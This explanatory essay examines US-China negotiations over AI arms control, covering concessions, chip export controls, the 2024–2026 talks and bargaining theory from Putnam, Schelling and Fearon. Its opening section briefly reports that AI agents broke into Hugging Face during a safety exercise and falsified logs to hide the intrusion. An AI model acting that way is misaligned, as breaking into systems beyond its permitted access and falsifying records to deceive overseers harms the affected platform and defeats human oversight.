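# Domestic politics and great-power concessions in AI arms control

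## What governments would have to concede, and what they have agreed so far

AI arms control means limits that states agree to place on the development, deployment or military use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A significant agreement would need to include the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading systems. The two governments have held talks on AI since 2024 and announced a few understandings, but none of these is a treaty or limits what either country may build.

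Both governments have reason to avoid limits on AI because they treat it as a source of economic and military advantage, but they also have reason to fear accidents. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI and did this during a safety exercise, according to Reuters reporting summarised by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. If agents like these shut down a hospital or a power grid in the other country, it could look like a deliberate attack.

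Each side would have to make concessions to limit such risks by agreement. A concession is something a government gives up or accepts in a negotiation that it would not have chosen on its own. It is visible if the public or the leader's domestic rivals can see it and attribute it to the leader. Visibility matters because the public and rivals can punish a leader only for what they notice. Political scientists disagree about how often leaders are punished, and by whom.

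### Four kinds of concession

Proposals for AI arms control ask governments for very different things: declarations, restraint, transparency and resources.

A declaration is a public statement that a government will or will not do something, for instance that a human will always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It costs no money and requires no laboratory to close, but the government gives up an option it might want later. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is President Trump's name for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes how China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions more quickly and act faster than an adversary. A commander who has to wait for a human to approve each step loses some of that speed. At home, leaders can largely choose how visible a declaration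 is, and they tend to present it as an achievement, so it seems unlikely to anger anyone.

Restraint means that a country builds less AI than it could, or builds it more slowly. A government might cap the computing power that companies may use to train a model, or forbid systems above some level of capability. In doing so, it gives up part of its lead, or its hope of overtaking the other side. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, has observed that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Restraint is also hard to hide. Companies lose revenue that they had led investors to expect, and opposition politicians can easily complain that their country stopped while its rival did not.

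Transparency requires a government to tell the other side things it would rather keep to itself, or to let the other side look. The mildest form is a promise to report accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules obliging its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Reporting an accident also reveals a weakness, and Triolo thinks the durability of any channel will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The most intrusive form is inspection, with foreign experts inside a data centre or a military site. Inspections would also attract more public attention. A photograph of Chinese inspectors at a server hall in Texas would lead the news, whereas few voters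 will notice a telephone line between two ministries.

A resource concession gives a rival something it needs to build AI, above all chips. It is unusual among concessions because the side making it also earns money, as when an American company sells chips to China. People who regard the race with China as decisive will answer that no income makes up for the computing power China gains. The sale is easy to see and to attribute to the president, because the company needs a licence from the president's own officials.

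### Chips and export controls

Companies train AI models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, most of which the American firm Nvidia designs. Thousands of these chips, linked in a data centre, supply computing power, or compute. With more compute, a company can train larger models, run more experiments and operate more agents at once. Governments can also control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI, such as programs and ideas, which anyone can copy. Only a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from a small number of firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

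Since October 2022, US export controls have required companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department before selling China AI chips above certain performance thresholds or the equipment to make them. The controls are meant to limit how much compute Chinese companies and the Chinese military can assemble, so loosening them is a concession to China.

In November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H200 as Nvidia's second tier and said Chinese firms had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own chips, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind". On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover data centres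 outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, which lets them use chips without importing them.

President Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted China to have only "older chips" and could accept no sales at all, but that China would make its own chips if American companies did not sell, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he is right that China would make its own, refusing to sell would only delay China, and licensing sales would concede less than it seems to.

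China could make a resource concession of its own by allowing exports of the minerals it controls. It dominates the supply of several that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

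### The talks of 2024 to 2026

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

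Six months after Geneva, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published summaries of the meeting. This was hardly a concession for the United States, because the Pentagon had made it American policy in 2022. China moved further, since in May 2024 an American official was still urging China and Russia to match a pledge the United States, Britain and France had already made.

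The two governments returned to the subject during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). By July, the governments planned to hold talks in September, before Xi's return visit, and these would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

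Those talks took place on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, alongside trade negotiations. China officially described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the weekend to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

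The presidents met in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange in the dialogue is due "by November 2026". The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, and said that it "respects the US side's wording".

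The summit achieved little on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal AI agreement. Berkowitz noted that the governments also had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent suggested that future talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a November speech, he added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

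It is unclear whether the dialogue then held its November round. Experts had expected it around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Reuters, NPR and VOA reported what the presidents discussed but mentioned no separate session of officials. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, which is how The Korea Times had read the fact sheet in September.

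Bessent described the main AI result of Shenzhen in a CNBC television interview on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase covers more than the second, since most military decisions are not major actions. "Involved" is also loose, since it includes an officer who spends a few seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by a machine. According to VOA, the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's words beside the Chinese version, which is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a sentence that does not mention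 the military.

Trump's position shifted within two days. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. At the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated.

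### How firm the commitments are

No commitment in this record is legally binding. Neither the United States nor China has put one to its legislature for approval, and either president could drop any of them without breaking a law. Nor has either country accepted verification of compliance, so neither has an agreed way to check whether the other's command centres keep a human in charge.

| Date and place | What the two sides agreed | Kind of concession | Where it is on record |
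|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing beyond the exchange of views | Transparency, very slight | Separate accounts by each government |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration | Both governments' summaries |
| May 2026, Beijing | To hold a dialogue on AI | Transparency, slight | Chinese foreign ministry briefing |
| September 2026, Washington | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Transparency | White House fact sheet and Chinese foreign ministry statement |
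| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military actions | Declaration | Bessent's interview only |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | Unclear until someone defines them | Trump's remarks to reporters |

Restraint and chips are both missing from the table. Instead of conceding on chips, the United States tightened its controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Both leaders may well have picked the concessions that nobody at home would mind. But two rivals who distrust each other would probably produce much the same list even if domestic politics played no part, because they too would begin with concessions that are easy to make and easy to reverse. McGuire points to relations between the two countries rather than to voters or Congress, saying that the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship can accommodate.

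The next meeting is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian outlet Argumenty i Fakty (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Trade is likely to take up much of their time. Reuters expects decisions on tariff cuts and on the two countries' trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, to be made in Miami (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two governments do not appear to have announced any plan to discuss AI there.

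## Theory: bargaining abroad while needing approval at home

A leader can need approval at home for an agreement on AI even when no legislature votes on it, because officials have to carry it out and companies have to comply. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) is the standard account in political science of how this need affects what leaders agree to abroad.

### Two tables

In Putnam's account, each leader sits at two tables, an international one with foreign leaders and a domestic one with legislators, agency heads, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A move that helps at one table can hurt at the other, and the leader can't satisfy both with words alone, because the country ends up with a single policy.

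His main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japanese Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these promises. In each country, a faction had already wanted the policy but had been too weak to get it adopted. Schmidt acted reluctant in public while privately favouring the stimulus, and American negotiators sometimes invited their counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. So what looks like a concession may be something the leader already wanted but could not get without foreign pressure.

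Putnam divides the process into negotiation, which produces a tentative agreement, and ratification, in which people at home accept or reject it. Ratification can be a formal vote, as in the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, but it can also be informal and undemocratic. For example, Japan's military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In the 1980s, the American and Iranian governments both seemed to favour trading arms for hostages, but their negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. The same reasoning can apply to China, where party leaders or generals might withhold approval without a vote.

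People at home must choose between the agreement and no agreement, even if they can imagine a better one, because any change reopens the negotiation abroad. A government's win-set is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home under this constraint. Two governments can reach an agreement that holds only if their win-sets overlap. Britain and Argentina negotiated for years before the Falklands War of 1982, and one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap at all.

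### Dividing a cut in computing power

As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States and China want to cut the computing power they use to train AI by a fixed total and must divide the cut between them. Let x be the American share of the cut, in percent, so that China's share is 100 − x. Each country has a ratifier, the person or group whose approval decides whether a deal passes. The US ratifier accepts any x up to 55. The Chinese ratifier accepts any x of 40 or more, so China would make at most 60 percent of the cut. Both ratifiers would therefore approve any deal with x from 40 to 55.

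Let U be the largest American share that the US ratifier accepts, and C the smallest American share that the Chinese ratifier accepts. A deal is possible only if C ≤ U. In this example, the range from C to U is 15 points wide, and both ratifiers prefer any deal inside it to no deal. But the United States wants to settle near 40 and China near 55. For simplicity, assume they settle at the midpoint, 47.5.

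### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

A ratifier's limit depends heavily on how bad having no deal would be. Putnam reasons that people who lose little without an agreement are harder to satisfy, and that self-sufficient countries such as the United States should therefore make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. An American who believes the United States is winning the AI race might refuse to go above 45, but might accept 60 if AI agents had just shut down a hospital.

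In the example, every American would like x to be lower, and Americans differ only in how much risk of losing the deal they would accept to lower it. Arms control often has this structure. Hardly anyone complains that a treaty cuts the other side's weapons too much, so disagreement at home comes mostly from hawks pushing for a lower limit.

Some issues divide people over what they want, and that division can make a deal easier. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B. Suppose 45 percent of constituents would accept A but prefer no deal to B, another 45 percent would accept B but prefer no deal to A, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each agreement would then beat no deal with 55 percent of the vote, so negotiators can choose between them. If instead 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, B would fail and negotiators would have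 only A. Chip exports look more like the divided case than cuts in computing do, because chipmakers gain from sales that security hawks oppose. A Chinese negotiator who asks for chips has potential allies in American industry, but one who asks Americans for a larger cut in computing probably has very few.

The win-set also depends on who is paying attention. According to Putnam, when an issue becomes political, it often draws in groups that worry less about having no deal, which shrinks the win-set. He thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s and is one reason diplomats value secrecy. This part of his theory bears most directly on visible concessions. If he is right, a 50 percent share that would pass quietly could fail in public. Leaders sometimes gamble on publicity, though. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson toured the country in a failed attempt to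 build support for the Versailles Treaty.

Political institutions also affect the size of the win-set. If 100 senators are lined up from most to least willing, a simple majority needs the 51st, who might accept up to 55, while a treaty needs the 67th, who might accept only up to 45. Strong party discipline widens the win-set because the leader can count on more votes. Independence from constituents also widens it, which would seem to make agreement easier for an authoritarian government. But Putnam points out that such a government also finds it harder to claim convincingly that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. Xi has no body as public as the Senate, which American negotiators can cite as a constraint.

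Negotiators can change their own win-sets. A leader who denounces the other country's behaviour shows resolve abroad, but may leave supporters unwilling to accept a compromise later. A popular leader can get more approved at home than an unpopular one, so each side has some interest in the other leader's popularity. During the Panama talks, American officials worried that delay endangered the Panamanian leader Omar Torrijos, because they expected Panama to be almost impossible to negotiate with if he fell.

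### Cheating and failing to deliver

Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a government breaks an agreement because it gains by cheating, and involuntary defection when a leader means to keep a promise but cannot win approval for it at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to approve the change.

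Voluntary and involuntary defection can be hard to tell apart from abroad, and a leader who wants to cheat may blame the legislature. They also need different remedies. Inspectors could discover that a company was secretly training a model above an agreed limit, but they could not help a president who was eleven votes short in the Senate. A smaller win-set raises the risk of involuntary defection, so a government has good reason to ask whether the other leader can win approval at home as well as whether he is honest.

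At Bonn, people worried much more about whether leaders could win approval at home for what they had promised than about whether they would cheat. Germany and Japan irreversibly enacted their parts of the deal more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, with no clause to protect them if he did nothing. Such trust between allies is a poor guide to how Washington and Beijing would handle a cut in computing power, because each would worry about both problems.

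### Why tied hands can help

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede. When many deals would suit both sides, each knows that the other would rather give some ground than lose the agreement, so there is no obvious place to stop. If one negotiator clearly can't concede, the other must concede to get a deal. Schelling summed this up as "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

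Suppose the largest share of the cut that the US ratifier will accept falls from 55 to 45 percent. The president can now truthfully tell Xi that a 50 percent share would fail at home. Only deals from 40 to 45 percent remain, and the middle of the range drops from 47.5 to 42.5, so the United States makes five percentage points less of the cut because its ratifier became harder to please. American officials used this argument in the Panama Canal negotiations, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators had to find the treaty acceptable.

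But if the limit falls to 35, no deal is possible, because China will not accept an American share below 40. China can also limit the concessions it is able to make, as the lower rows of the table show. All the numbers are invented.

| US ratifier accepts up to | Chinese ratifier accepts from | Possible deals | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 40 | 40 to 55 | 47.5 |
| 45 | 40 | 40 to 45 | 42.5 |
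| 35 | 40 | None | None |
| 55 | 50 | 50 to 55 | 52.5 |
| 45 | 50 | None | None |

A limit of 45 helps the United States and a minimum of 50 helps China, but no agreement can satisfy both. Schelling himself warned that a fixed position could lead to stalemate.

### Limits of the claim

Political scientists later called Schelling's claim the "Schelling conjecture" and tried to work out when it holds. Helen Milner argued in *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) that divisions between a country's executive and its legislature generally make international cooperation less likely, and that a demanding legislature helps the executive get better terms only within limits. The drop from 45 to 35 in the example illustrates her point. A president would want a Senate that is hard to satisfy, but not so hard that China gives up on an agreement.

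How much a constraint helps also depends on how negotiators are assumed to choose among possible deals. Milner and Peter Rosendorff used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected that their model excluded some of the compromise one should expect in real bargaining.

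The choice of rule also changes the numbers in the computing example. Suppose the president personally would accept 55, China would accept 40, and the Nash rule applies to those two limits. Without a Senate, they would settle at 47.5. A Senate limit of 50 would make no difference, because 47.5 already satisfies it. A limit of 45 would move the deal to 45 rather than 42.5, which helps the United States half as much. The constraint still helps, but only when it rules out the deal the leaders would otherwise have made.

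Tarar (2001) noted in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* that earlier formal models generally let only one side face a domestic constraint. His model constrains both. If one negotiator faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. That supports Schelling, provided each side knows what the other can accept. Tarar found that the opposite can happen when they don't know. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing course alone), delay leaves both worse off than if neither had been constrained. But incomplete information does not always remove the advantage of a high constraint.

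The effect of a ratification constraint also depends on whom the leader answers to. With another model, Tarar (2005) found in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* that the constraint helps leaders who answer to voters across the whole country, as many presidents do. This description fits an American president but not a Chinese leader, who depends on the Communist Party and never faces a national election, so constraints may not help both leaders in the same way.

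### Exaggeration and disbelief

If having tied hands brings better terms, every negotiator has a reason to claim that their hands are tied. The US president can say that the Senate will stop at 45 when it would accept 55. Xi can say that his colleagues will not accept less than 50. Each leader knows more about his own country's politics than the other does, so the claims are hard to dismiss, but each knows that the other has a reason to lie.

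Suppose the president says the US limit is 45, but China thinks the limit is equally likely to be 45 or 55. China can make one final demand, and it values a deal by how far x exceeds its minimum of 40. Demanding 45 gives it a sure gain of 5 points. Demanding 55 gives it 15 points if the president is bluffing and nothing if he is telling the truth, or 7.5 points on average. So China demands 55. If the president was telling the truth, the talks fail, even though both ratifiers would have accepted anything from 40 to 45. With these invented numbers, China should settle for 45 only if it thinks the president's claim is at least two-thirds likely to be true.

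An honest president therefore needs a way to prove the limit. Putnam says a negotiator does best to show that the proposed deal is sure to pass at home but that one slightly better for the other side would probably fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the Germans, and later explained his political problems to Schmidt in a long private conversation. Carter convinced Schmidt that he could not end oil price controls immediately but could by 1981. A negotiator can also put a trial agreement to a vote and let it fail, which is convincing but may be hard to recover from.

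A government that fears the other side may not ratify will want something extra for taking the risk, so it has a reason to exaggerate its doubts. Governments also often misjudge each other's politics even when they try to get them right. Most American officials at Bonn did not realise that Schmidt wanted the stimulus he was resisting. American officials probably find it even harder to judge what Xi's colleagues would accept, because Chinese leaders do not argue in public as members of Congress do.

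### Side payments

A side payment is a benefit that a leader gives domestic opponents in exchange for accepting an agreement. It can rescue a deal that would otherwise fail. If the US ratifier will accept at most 35 and China will accept no less than 40, no deal is possible. A side payment that the ratifier values at 10 points raises its limit to 45, so deals from 40 to 45 become possible. In general, if C is China's minimum and U is the US ratifier's original limit, a side payment worth s to the ratifier changes the condition for a deal from C ≤ U to C ≤ U + s. In this example, s must be at least 5.

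The payment's effect depends on how much it is worth to the people whose votes are in doubt. A benefit worth billions to the whole country may change no votes if it goes to people who already support the deal, while a much smaller one may win over the deciding senator. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements during the fight over the Panama Canal Treaty.

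The other country can also provide the benefit, and may be able to offer people at home something that no domestic bargain could. For example, China might ease its limits on mineral exports in a way that especially helped manufacturers in a few undecided senators' states. But at x = 45, China is only 5 points above its minimum, so it would refuse to provide a benefit that set it back more than 5 points. The minerals would have to be worth at least twice as much to the US ratifier as China would lose by exporting them. The Chinese ratifier might also object to the exports, in which case they become another concession that someone in Beijing has to defend.

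### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that leaders sign whatever their ratifiers will accept, but real leaders have preferences of their own. If the US president would rather have no deal than accept an American share above 38, there will be no deal above 38, even if the US ratifier would accept 55. Putnam accounts for this by giving the chief negotiator a veto. He notes that in 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France would also have accepted, but Wilson refused. Someone who knew only that the treaty had failed might have blamed the Senate.

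A leader may also reject a deal that could win approval at home because it would offend the groups that keep him in power, or he may want the meeting more than the agreement. Putnam thought Western summits had come to emphasise publicity over substance because heads of government gained at home from appearing on the world stage. The same could be true of the Trump–Xi summits of 2026. In *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, Milne (2011) used new archival research on the talks to end the Vietnam War to challenge Putnam's theory, including its portrayal of governments as negotiating abroad with a single goal.

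This account also leaves out enforcement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes cooperation as two linked problems. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then each has to resist the temptation to cheat on it. A share of 45 might satisfy both ratifiers and still fail because neither country could check the other's data centres. Fear of cheating could also lower the US limit, since a senator who expects China to cheat will accept a smaller American cut, or none. Ratification and verification are therefore hard to separate in practice.

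A theory that starts from the Bonn summit may also apply less well to rivals. At Bonn, pressure from allies helped Schmidt and Carter do what some of their own officials wanted. Putnam suspected that pressure is more likely to cause a backlash when people see its source as an adversary. If so, public Chinese calls for restraint could weaken the Americans who also favor it.

The biggest gap is that the model takes the ratifiers' limits as given. Putnam said that it needs an accompanying theory of domestic politics that explains who has power and what they want. Without one, nobody can say whether the US limit is 55 or 35, or how far it would fall if the concession became visible. Both depend heavily on whether voters punish leaders for backing down from public commitments (audience costs) and whether they trust hawks more than doves to make peace. Even if voters do trust hawks more, the formal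 model in *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) implies that a hawk may reject an agreement that would benefit both countries when voters choose between candidates based on what they expect each to do in office.

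## Theory: who punishes concessions, and why

Political scientists disagree about who punishes a leader for making a concession. Some point to voters, others to the advisers, legislators and officers around the leader, and studies of China add nationalist protesters. The punishment may also depend on the leader's reputation, since people may accept a concession from a hawk that they would reject from a dove. Most of this research concerns wars and military crises, and parts of it apply to an AI agreement better than others.

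### Breaking a threat and making a concession

Audience cost theory comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

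Suppose a leader would lose 4 points of political support by conceding the disputed issue and 10 by going to war, and each week of public threats adds 2 points to the loss from conceding. At first, the leader would much rather concede. After three weeks, conceding would lose the leader 4 + (3 × 2) = 10 points, the same as war, and after four weeks it would lose 12. The leader now prefers to fight, so an opponent who understands this should give way. If both leaders pass that point before either understands the other's position, they go to war. This danger also discourages bluffing, which is why an opponent can learn something from a public threat.

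The original 4 points are not an audience cost. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that Fearon separated the loss from conceding the issue (s), which is the same whenever a leader concedes, from the extra loss that builds up during the crisis (a), which is the audience cost his theory is about. A leader who concedes without having threatened anything loses only s, while one who backs down after a public threat loses s + a.

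Many AI concessions would involve only s, the political penalty for the concession itself. If a president who had never mentioned inspectors agreed to let Chinese experts into American data centres, voters might be furious, but he would not have broken his word. If he had promised during his campaign never to let Chinese inspectors in, the same agreement would carry a penalty of s + a, where a is the penalty for breaking the promise. Trump's remark about letting China have only "older chips" could expose him to a as well if he later licensed the newest ones, although he could argue about what counts as old.

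In principle, audience costs could also help an agreement last, because domestic audiences would punish a leader who broke a public promise to respect a limit on computing power. But Snyder and Borghard note that audience cost theorists generally treat promises differently from threats, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, reduces Fearon's argument to five premises:

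- Backing down costs a leader something beyond the price of conceding the issue.
- This extra cost rises as the crisis escalates.
- It can rise so far that the leader prefers war.
- Leaders have no other way to coerce each other.
- Trying to coerce an opponent does not make it more costly for the opponent to concede.

If pressure from an adversary tends to cause a backlash, as Putnam suspected, the premise that public threats don't make it politically harder for an opponent to concede looks doubtful for talks between Washington and Beijing. Slantchev points out that later theorists have dropped this premise and studied what happens when public threats do have that effect. In that case, both governments have a reason to make their demands in private.

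Fearon's model assumes that people at home will punish a leader who backs down, but it doesn't explain why. They may believe that empty threats damage the country's reputation, or they may take a failed bluff as a sign of incompetence. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, published by Duck of Minerva, describes an experiment in which the leader's perceived competence mattered more than the country's reputation. If that is generally true, a president who had sworn never to limit American AI could change course with little punishment at home, provided he had a convincing reason.

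Many scholars expect audience costs to be higher in democracies, but Slantchev stresses that Fearon offered this only as a working hypothesis, not as part of his model. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimated audience costs country by country rather than using democracy as a proxy. It found that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing the executive, and historical rivalries were all important.

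### What crisis histories show

Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for leaders who suffered politically just for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. They picked cases that should have suited the theory, such as crises with a clear ultimatum. Leaders nearly always preferred vague threats that left them a way out. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had been consistent. In 1994, for example, President Bill Clinton threatened to invade Haiti when only 31 percent of Americans supported it, so he had more reason to fear punishment for carrying out the threat than for dropping it.

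The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. President John F. Kennedy made threats and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, but in his first public warning, on 4 September, Kennedy said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. He gave that warning under pressure from a hawkish public. Even before the news of the missiles, 70 percent of Americans wanted tougher measures against Cuba, though not war. In private, he and his brother Robert agreed that he would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing.

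Kennedy regretted the September warning and told his advisers that it had made inaction riskier. He may have meant that Americans would punish him or that the Soviet Union would stop believing him. Snyder and Borghard conclude that any audience cost was secondary, because hawkish Americans would have objected to the missiles with or without the warning. They also think Khrushchev had no coherent understanding of how such costs might constrain Kennedy, even though his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told him to expect a "political explosion" in the United States.

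Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the example above, s matters much more than a. A president could therefore break a promise never to slow American AI without much penalty if most voters wanted it slowed anyway. But if most voters opposed any limit that also suited China, they would punish him for agreeing to one even if he had promised nothing.

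The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in 2012, after studying great-power crises from the 1870s to the 1960s. He argued, in Slantchev's summary, that democratic leaders avoid statements that would tie their hands, that opponents ignore any that are made, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev agrees that other factors were more important in many crises, but objects that leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments if these had no effect. He also finds support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco. His government then accepted an outcome that many Germans saw as a humiliation, and suffered huge political damage as a result.

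Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that case histories can settle the matter. A leader who plans to use public anger as a bargaining tool has good reason not to write the plan down, so its absence from the archives proves little. They are also ambivalent about the theory and think its foundations need better evidence, particularly the assumption that the public knows enough about a crisis to react as Fearon expects. That assumption seems especially weak for AI, because very few voters could work out for themselves whether a limit on computing power favoured China. Most would rely on politicians, generals and journalists to tell them.

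### Advisers, legislators and officers

Saunders (2024) argues in *The Insiders' Game* that elites, rather than the public, are the main constraint on a democratic leader's decisions about war. Presidents Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon continued the Vietnam War, and Barack Obama the war in Afghanistan, despite strong or rising popular opposition. She concentrates on presidential advisers, legislators and military officials (Brookings Institution, *The insiders' game*, 2024).

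Each of these groups could punish a leader for an AI concession. An adviser could resign and explain why on television. Legislators could hold hearings or pass a law forbidding the Commerce Department from licensing certain chips. A general could testify that a limit on military AI would lead to American deaths, which could put a technical clause on the front page. Since these people follow the subject closely, they might object to a concession that the public had barely noticed.

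A president can bargain with elites. He might bring a sceptical senator into the talks early, change a clause the armed forces dislike, or offer a side payment, such as more money for defending American networks. This bargaining can start long before an agreement exists, and it may leave no trace in opinion polls. Elites can also constrain a president without punishing him, if advisers talk him out of a concession before he offers it to China.

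Elite politics tends to make wartime policy more hawkish, according to the Cato Institute's summary of Saunders's argument. If the same is true of AI talks, a president would face more pressure to refuse limits than polls suggest. But her book is about the use of force, and AI also involves companies, which are outside her three groups and do not all want the same thing. A chipmaker that hopes to sell to China may well lobby for a concession that officers and legislators oppose.

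Elite pressure is also hard to separate from voter pressure. During the missile crisis, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon warned in a note that letting the Soviet Union finish its bases could hand Republicans the House of Representatives. Dillon was an insider pressing the president, but his warning was about an election. Snyder and Borghard also cite a statistical study by Kenneth Schultz in which democratic leaders rarely made irrevocable threats unless the opposition party agreed with the policy. The opposition's position matters partly because it can appeal to voters. A cleaner test of Saunders's argument would be a popular AI agreement that failed, or badly hurt the president, because insiders opposed it.

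Elites may constrain a Chinese leader too. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat can face audience costs when elites have a reason to punish him and can coordinate to do so. Foreign governments must also be able to see that he is at risk for his threats to gain credibility. Her statistical analysis of military disputes supported the view that most autocracies can generate audience costs as well as democracies can.

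The condition that elites can coordinate against their leader is doubtful in Xi's case. A Politburo member or general who thought Xi had conceded too much on AI would have to find allies without Xi learning of it. American officials would struggle to tell whether such a group existed. Elites who can't remove a leader may punish someone below him instead. Slantchev notes that after Russia gave way to Britain at the Congress of Berlin in 1878, Russians blamed their ambassador, Pyotr Shuvalov, and his career never recovered. A Chinese negotiator might therefore be more cautious about AI concessions than Xi himself.

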